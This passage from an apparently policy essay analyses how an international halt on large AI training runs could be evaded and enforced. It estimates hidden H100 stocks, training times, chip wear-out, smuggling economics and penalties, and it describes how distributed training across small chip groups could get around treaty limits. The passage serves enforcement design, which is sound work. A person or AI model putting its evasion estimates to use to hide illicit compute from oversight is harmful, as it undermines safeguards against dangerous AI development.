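The guess also becomes harder to meet as the stock grows. If the same share escaped from about 55 million H100e at the end of 2026, between 25,000 and 1.25 million H100e would leak. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so a given leak is no less dangerous for being a smaller share of a larger total.

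### What the missing chips could do

The damage depends on how many of the chips work together. For a single cluster,

training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of each × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice, since it spends some of its time waiting for data. An H100 can do 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 of them would reach the treaty's limit in

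10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days

| H100e in one cluster | 10^24 operations (treaty limit) | 10^25 operations (about GPT-4) | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

These estimates are two and a half times as long as those of Scher and colleagues, who assume 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation. Under either set of assumptions, even the low end of MIRI's guess would be enough chips to break the treaty within a week. Training something far beyond GPT-4 would take the same 10,000 chips most of a year, which would give investigators a much better chance of detecting it.

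A leak of 500,000 H100e, the high end of the guess, would be too large to hide in one place, so its owners would have to spread it over many sites. The largest data centre in the world had about 300,000 H100e in June 2025, according to Epoch AI. Based on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the leak would have four-fifths of the computing power that SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, was using in December 2025.

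Scattered chips are much worse at training because they have to exchange so much data. In a common arrangement, each site trains a copy of the model on different text and then sends the others its corrections. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of corrections is 140 gigabytes. Sending it would take:

- about 0.35 seconds at 400 gigabytes per second, the speed of an H800's links to its neighbours;
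- about 45 seconds at 25 gigabits per second, the draft treaty's limit on connections between unmonitored groups of chips;
- about 19 minutes over a 1-gigabit office connection.

Sending the data for a training run with 100,000 exchanges would take three and a half years on the office connection. The sites can compress their corrections or exchange them less often, but the model then usually learns less from the same amount of computing.

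These methods work well enough to worry MIRI. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* acknowledged that someone could get around the draft treaty by collecting thousands of chips in groups just under the 16 H100e limit and training across them over the internet. The treaty already forbade this, but if inspectors found one group, its owner could deny any connection to the rest. MIRI's evidence comes from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to training runs of sizes nobody has tried.

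MIRI's solution is to limit memory as well as speed. An unmonitored group could have no more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This matters most for chips that have a lot of memory for their speed. The larger version of the A100 has as much memory as an H100, so the new rule would allow only 16 of them in one place, down from about 50 under the speed limit alone. MIRI calculates that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. The organisers would need workers to install and repair tens of thousands of sites, and at least one of them would probably reveal the operation.

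Small groups of chips would still be useful for research. The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites a study which found that about two-thirds of recent improvements in AI methods needed less computing speed than 16 H100s provide. Someone who hid 10,000 chips in 625 small groups could also later bring them together in one building and pass the treaty's limit in three days.

### How quickly hidden chips would wear out

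Chips break, and a secret owner would have trouble replacing them. If the same share fails every year,

chips left after t years = starting number × (1 − annual failure rate)^t

For a hidden stock that starts at 500,000 H100e, the result depends enormously on the failure rate:

| Years after the treaty starts | 5% fail each year | 20% fail each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 387,000 | 164,000 |
| 10 | 299,000 | 54,000 |
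| 20 | 179,000 | 5,800 |

At 20 percent a year, the stock would take about 17 years to fall to 10,000. At 5 percent, it would take 76 years.

Nobody has good enough data to choose between these rates. Epoch AI says only that AI hardware generally lasts for several years and that the exact figures are controversial. A 20 percent rate would mean an average life of five years, and a 5 percent rate would mean 20 years. Owners today often retire working chips because newer ones are cheaper to run. Under a halt, they would have reason to keep old chips running, and they could repair one broken server with parts from another. Chips switched off in storage should last even longer. The 20 percent rate may be about right for a secret cluster in constant use, but a government that stored its chips for later use could probably lose a much smaller share each year.

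Better training methods could also make up for the lost chips. If a fifth of the chips failed each year but developers needed a fifth less computing to train the same model, the remaining chips could do as much as before. Historically, the computing needed has fallen far faster, by two-thirds each year. So chip failures would make the world safer only if the treaty's restrictions on research also worked.

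### Supply under each version of the ban

A monitored-use halt would keep the factories open, so some new chips could still escape. The hidden stock would eventually settle at

chips escaping each year ÷ share failing each year

If governments limited production to 5 million H100e a year, far below the 30 to 40 million added in 2026, and inspectors lost track of one chip in a thousand, 5,000 H100e would go missing each year. The hidden stock would never disappear while production continued. It would settle at 25,000 H100e if 20 percent of it failed each year, or 100,000 if 5 percent did.

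A full chip ban would end that flow, but more chips would probably go missing at the start, because owners would lose their chips rather than just have to accept inspectors. As an invented example, suppose 500,000 H100e escaped a full ban, while 100,000 escaped a monitored-use halt at the start and 5,000 new ones escaped each year after. If 20 percent of hidden chips failed each year in both cases, the full ban would leave more hidden chips for the first 12 years and fewer after that. The same pattern should hold whenever a full ban drives many more owners into hiding. A monitored-use halt would then leave fewer hidden chips if the pause lasted a few years, and a full ban would eventually leave fewer if it lasted several decades, as MIRI thinks a halt might have to.

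A full ban wouldn't remove the need for factory inspections either. The plants that make AI chips can also make phone chips, so inspectors would have to check that they had stopped making AI chips. Inspections would at least be simpler, since any new AI chip would be proof of a violation.

### Countries that stay outside

Epoch AI estimates that about 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10 percent in China. The remaining 18 percent would be roughly 10 million H100e at the end of 2026. A country with 1 percent of the world's stock would have about 550,000 H100e, more than MIRI's highest estimate of how many would escape everywhere else. If it could use them all together, it could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about five days.

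These chips would be outside the treaty but not necessarily hidden, so members would know which countries to threaten. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes banning imports of AI services from those countries and refusing to sell them AI chips or the machines that make such chips. Its draft treaty would also require members to get permission before selling them ordinary processors made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, which include many of the chips in phones and computers. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could escalate to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling its hardware.

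Most of these measures work slowly compared with a training run. Sanctions take months to hurt, and a country's existing chips would last for years without replacements. The team therefore thinks it is vital for every country with a very large number of chips to join the ban. Many of these countries depend on trade with the United States or China, so the two governments would have considerable influence if they acted together.

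A member that later withdrew would have to spend 12 months helping to disable its large clusters. A government leaving to train a forbidden model would be unlikely to cooperate, so the other members would have to be ready to disable the clusters themselves.

Smaller countries could become havens even if they owned few chips. They may be reluctant to join a ban because monitoring is expensive, even with the help that MIRI wants richer members to give. Malaysia and Singapore eventually helped Washington act against smugglers, partly because they wanted to keep buying American chips. A country that had lost its legal supply would have less reason to turn smugglers away. A member government might also pay such a country to host a secret project, and researchers who could no longer do the work at home might move there.

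Ten thousand H100s would need about 14 megawatts, including cooling, which even many poor countries could provide. Intelligence services would have their best chance of noticing such a site during construction. Once the chips were running, the services would have about three days before the site passed the treaty's limit.

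## Would outlawing large training runs raise or lower demand?

A ban on large training runs would probably reduce demand for smuggled chips if chips stayed legal for other uses. Most of today's buyers would then have little reason to break the law. The remaining buyers would care less about price and could do more harm with each chip.

Whether that makes the black market larger depends on whether one measures chips sold, money spent or danger per chip, which needn't rise together. Dealers might sell a tenth as many chips as today for the same total, and a single secret project might buy most of them.

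### What enforcement does to prices and spending

*The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) analyzes how enforcement changes a market, using illegal drugs as its main example. In the basic model, many smugglers compete, so the price just covers their costs, including goods lost to the police and the risk of prison. Tougher enforcement raises those costs, so smugglers charge more and customers buy less.

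How much less depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one percent. For small changes,

percentage change in spending ≈ (1 − elasticity) × percentage change in price

If the elasticity is below 1, enforcement makes customers spend more in total, even though they buy fewer goods. For a large price rise with a constant elasticity,

new quantity = old quantity × (new price ÷ old price)^(−elasticity)

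If the price quadruples, the quantity halves and spending doubles with an elasticity of 0.5, while the quantity falls to an eighth and spending halves with an elasticity of 1.5. The table applies this to Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling in 2025, at a resale price of $50,000 per H100e.

| | 2025 | Price quadruples, elasticity 0.5 | Price quadruples, elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e sold in a year | 480,000 | 240,000 | 60,000 |
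| Price per H100e | $50,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total spending | $24 billion | $48 billion | $12 billion |

In the middle column, enforcers have halved the number of chips, but smugglers have twice as much money to spend on bribes, false paperwork and transport. Becker and colleagues call this result paradoxical. When demand is inelastic, a harsher crackdown draws more resources into the illegal trade.

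They put the elasticity for drugs at about 0.5 but warn that there are no reliable estimates. Nobody has measured it for smuggled chips. Chinese prices rose several-fold in 2026, but demand was growing at the same time and nobody counted the sales, so the elasticity can't be inferred from the rise. A company should stop buying once a chip costs more than it can earn, which suggests that commercial demand is fairly elastic, but a government seeking a military advantage doesn't have that limit.

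That difference is easy to miss in an average. Suppose companies buy 99,000 smuggled chips a year with an elasticity of 1.5, and one secret project buys 1,000 at any price. If the price quadruples, the companies buy only about 12,400. The number of chips sold falls by 87 percent and total spending by nearly half, but the project still buys its 1,000.

This also affects whom enforcers should pursue. To reduce drug use, Becker and colleagues would target small, weak suppliers, because driving them out raises the price, while pursuing the most efficient suppliers mainly cuts their profits. That advice suits a good whose harm is proportional to the amount sold. But for chips, one supplier who can deliver 1,000 to a single building matters more than 50 dealers who sell 20 each to shops and universities.

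Enforcement also has to be worth its cost. With an elasticity of 0.5, the economists calculate that a drug war makes sense only if drug use harms others by more than twice its value to users. If superintelligence would kill everyone, as MIRI argues, the harm from illegal training would far exceed that threshold. Someone who thinks the danger is slight has much less reason to pay for enforcement.

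### Why most of today's buyers would lose interest

The calculation for 2025 assumes that customers want chips as much as before. A training ban would change demand too, because most customers today are companies that want to sell AI services openly or use AI in their ordinary business.

A company that trained a model above the treaty's limit would have trouble selling it, since an inspector could sign up as a customer. Serving the public would also take many chips, and under the draft agreement the operators of declared data centres could have to report what their chips were running. Inspectors could rerun some of the jobs to verify the reports. To avoid these checks, the company would need a second hidden stock of chips to serve its customers.

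A company that trained a model illegally might try to pass it off as an old one. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Many are free to download, and the draft would let people modify them slightly, so inspectors would have to tell a lightly modified old model from an illegal new one. The company could also keep its model private and use it to trade shares or write software. That would be much harder to notice, but the model would have to be a lot better than the legal ones to justify the risk.

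Companies in countries outside the treaty could still sell at home, but the import ban that the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes would cut off many of their foreign customers. The team also expects such companies to lobby against joining, since they would keep the profits of a breakthrough and wouldn't pay for the damage if it went wrong.

Monitored lawful use would meet much of the remaining demand. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that about two-thirds of the chips Chinese companies are using for AI are running models rather than training them. Under the draft, owners could keep running models, though those with small clusters might have to move their chips into a shared data centre and connect remotely, as cloud customers already do.

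For these owners, inspection would work rather like a tax. Becker and colleagues argue that governments can often reduce consumption more cheaply by taxing a legal good than by banning it, because customers stay with legal sellers as long as the taxed price is below the smuggler's. If an H100 costs $30,000 legally and $50,000 on the black market, inspection could cost the owner as much as $20,000 per chip before smuggling became cheaper, and more once the risk of punishment is counted.

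A ban on large training runs alone could still leave users without a legal source of computing power. Under the draft treaty, a data centre's chips would have to be switched off if the treaty's technical body couldn't be confident that the centre was obeying the rules. Inspectors could also limit the chips' speed or the connections between them. A few such orders would do little harm. But if inspectors had to shut down much of the industry because their methods weren't good enough, hospitals and banks would start to need smuggled chips, and demand would be much the same as under a full chip ban.

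### Denying chips to countries outside the treaty

Denying a country computing power can give it more reason to evade the ban. The draft presumes that members will refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, so a company in a non-member country that only wanted to run a chatbot would be in the same position as a Chinese company under today's export controls. It would have a lawful business, money to spend and a government with no duty to stop it from evading the ban.

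Under the draft, users in non-member countries could legally use AI chips only by renting monitored ones in member countries over the internet. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban this too if they needed to put more pressure on non-members. Governments should be cautious about such a ban, because while it might persuade some countries to join, it would give ordinary users in the others a motive to smuggle. The H20 episode suggests, though it doesn't prove, that buyers turn to smugglers when they can no longer buy a chip legally.

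Countries cut off from foreign chips would also have more reason to develop their own, or to find training methods that need fewer. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that research outside the treaty could in principle cancel out the members' advantage in chips. But it thinks this would take a country with little computing power many years.

### When everyone else stops

A halt could make the remaining buyers willing to pay far more. Today, someone who trained a model on 10,000 smuggled H100s would be well behind companies with hundreds of thousands of chips. If those companies stopped, the same 10,000 chips might eventually put their owner in the lead. The MIRI Technical Governance Team worries that a state might "dash for the finish line" if it thinks it can reach superintelligence before others can intervene. Other governments that found out might then leave the treaty and join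 the race.

A high price wouldn't stop a buyer like that. At ten times today's black-market price, 10,000 H100s would cost $5 billion, less than Huawei spent on chipmaking equipment in 2024. A government that valued the lead at $1 trillion could justify paying $5 billion for a one percent chance of getting it, if it ignored the risk of punishment.

Getting ahead would be harder than this suggests. A training run just over the treaty's limit would produce a model no better than those anyone can already download. The project would need a far larger run, and 10,000 H100s would take about ten months to complete even one of 10^26 operations. It would also have to make its own discoveries, because the treaty would restrict the research that developers now copy from one another.

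The value of smuggled chips also depends on what the buyer believes about the danger of AI. A leader who accepted MIRI's argument would see no benefit in winning a race that ends in human extinction, so Scher and colleagues describe the incentives to cheat as illusory. But the leaders who accept the argument are the ones most likely to sign and comply, and the highest bids for smuggled chips would come from people who think MIRI is wrong.

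Governments would also worry about what a secret project elsewhere might have achieved, which could tempt them to start their own. The MIRI Technical Governance Team discusses a proposal for inspectors to run a supervised "shadow" project, using only as many chips as they think a cheat could have hidden. This might reassure governments that nobody was close to superintelligence. But it would require the dangerous research that the treaty exists to prevent, and the post's author is undecided about it.

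Large states might not buy from smugglers, since they could keep some of their own chips out of the count. The black market would matter most to states with money but few chips, much as the Khan nuclear smuggling network mattered to Libya.

### Could a drug cartel build a superintelligence?

In a comment on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's post on cheating, a reader gave several reasons to worry about drug cartels. The reader argued that Latin American cartels have plenty of money, are already interested in unusual technology and weapons, and have proved very hard to defeat. A halt would leave the world full of chips with no legal use, and many AI researchers might defect in a "prohibition world". The cartels would be tempted by the chance to gain a decisive advantage while everyone else had stopped. The reader added that they could not easily join the treaty, because governments would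 have to recognise them as something like states.

The post's author agreed that this was a serious problem but disputed two of the premises. Chips would still have a strong legal market, though a weaker one than now, because people could run today's models on them under monitoring. Relatively few people know how to build the most advanced models, and the author expected social pressure and government efforts like those against terrorist recruitment to keep most of them from working for a cartel.

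If a halt on large training runs still allowed monitored uses of chips, owners who could earn money from their chips legally would have a reason to guard them and refuse criminals' offers. But the legal market would shrink. If chips that once trained models sat idle, their value on that market would fall, and a cartel could outbid honest buyers more easily. Under a full chip ban, owners who didn't hand over their chips could sell them only to criminals.

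The scarcity of experts gives weaker protection against a secret project. The author guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped work, progress in the methods behind advanced AI would slow to about a third of its present speed. Governments could keep track of 500 people, but a secret project wouldn't need most of them. Scher and colleagues cite David Luan, then the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a very large computing budget. A cartel might manage with a dozen of them and some less experienced staff. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns in its post on non-members that even a few researchers who moved abroad could give a project there a disproportionate boost.

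Coalition members could make those researchers expensive to hire by paying former AI developers to do safer research, as the team proposes. An international centre founded in 1994 used a similar approach to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Paying 500 people $1 million a year each would cost $500 million a year, a small sum for a coalition that included the United States and China. The salary might not satisfy someone who wanted to be the first to build a superintelligence.

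Scarcity also matters less if AI systems can do the research, which the post's author gives as one of the main reasons to agree on a halt soon. A monitored-use halt would leave existing models running. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was unclear whether the models available then could significantly speed up the creation of superintelligence. Models have improved a lot since, so a treaty signed now would leave a secret project with better assistants.

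The author's comparison with the spread of weapons of mass destruction works better for a cartel than for most other buyers. Cartels survive partly because they spread their business over many people and places. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would sit in one building, and an army that found it could destroy it. A cartel would also need to protect the building for months without earning anything from it, an odd investment for an organisation that already has a profitable trade.

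A cartel seems much more plausible as a smuggler than as an AI developer. It has smuggling routes, corrupt officials and experience enforcing deals that no court will uphold. It wouldn't need to be interested in superintelligence itself, as long as it had a customer who was. Becker and colleagues note that when the United States prohibited alcohol, most lawful producers left the business and were replaced by companies that were better at evading or bribing the police and courts. A chip ban could likewise replace sellers like Hsu, who lied to Lenovo and put down deposits, with people who threaten inspectors.

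### What severe penalties would do

Scher and colleagues write that penalties for forbidden research "may need to be severe". They suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants researchers to remain at risk of arrest even if they move to a country outside the treaty. Governments would presumably punish chip smugglers harshly too.

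The effect on smugglers depends on how many chips they handle. In the model of Becker and colleagues, the lowest price that makes smuggling worthwhile is

(cost of the chip + cost of avoiding detection + chance of capture × penalty) ÷ (1 − chance of capture)

The penalty here is what the smuggler would pay to avoid the punishment, per chip. The division allows for the chips that police seize, which earn nothing. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, avoiding detection costs another $5,000, and the chance of capture is 25 percent. A prison term doesn't grow in step with the number of chips, so a large smuggler can spread the risk more thinly:

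| Value the smuggler puts on avoiding prison | Chips in the scheme | Penalty per chip | Lowest worthwhile price | Profit per chip if not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $15,000 |
| $10 million | 50 | $200,000 | $113,000 | $78,000 |
| $100 million | 1,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 | $45,000 |
| $100 million | 50 | $2 million | $713,000 | $678,000 |

If large and small smugglers faced the same sentence and the same chance of capture, the large ones could always undercut the small ones. Long fixed sentences would therefore tend to drive out small smugglers, such as students and shopkeepers, and leave the trade to big organisations. Penalties that rose steeply with the number of chips, or better detection of large schemes, would avoid this.

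Severe penalties also raise the profit on a successful sale. The average smuggler is no better off than before, because the higher price only makes up for the greater risk, but those who aren't caught get the higher price without being punished. In the table, a large smuggler's profit on a successful sale triples when the fear of prison rises tenfold.

Ordinary sellers should still be fairly easy to deter. A sales manager at a server company has a good lawful income to lose, and the few sentences imposed so far could have been much harsher. One defendant in California got a year and a day. Punishing buyers might work even better. In the economists' model, the price depends on the sellers' costs, so a penalty that falls only on buyers reduces both the number of chips sold and the smugglers' income without raising the price. Chinese law currently imposes no such penalty on Chinese buyers.

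However, harsh punishment could discourage informants. A technician who had worked for months on a secret project might fear a life sentence if it were discovered. The draft would forbid governments to prosecute whistleblowers or otherwise retaliate against them, and would offer them asylum. Governments would need to convince people who had broken the law that they would keep this promise.

Prison terms do little to deter a state, which can protect its own agents. Sanctions may not work either, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge in the case of North Korea. The threat of an air strike might deter a small country, but the leaders of a nuclear-armed country would know that members would be much more reluctant to bomb it.

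The alternative is what the MIRI Technical Governance Team calls deterrence by denial: making the project likely to fail rather than threatening to punish it. Scher and colleagues mention several ways to do this that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large clusters. Members could keep important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a member left the treaty. Or factories could build a lock into every new chip that would disable it unless several governments kept renewing its licence.

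The lock would reduce demand directly, because a stolen chip that stopped working after a few months would be worth little even to a rich buyer. But a state might break the lock, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that locks able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop. Chips already in use would need refitting, and inspectors could refit only those they had found, so smugglers could charge more for the chips that remained unlocked.
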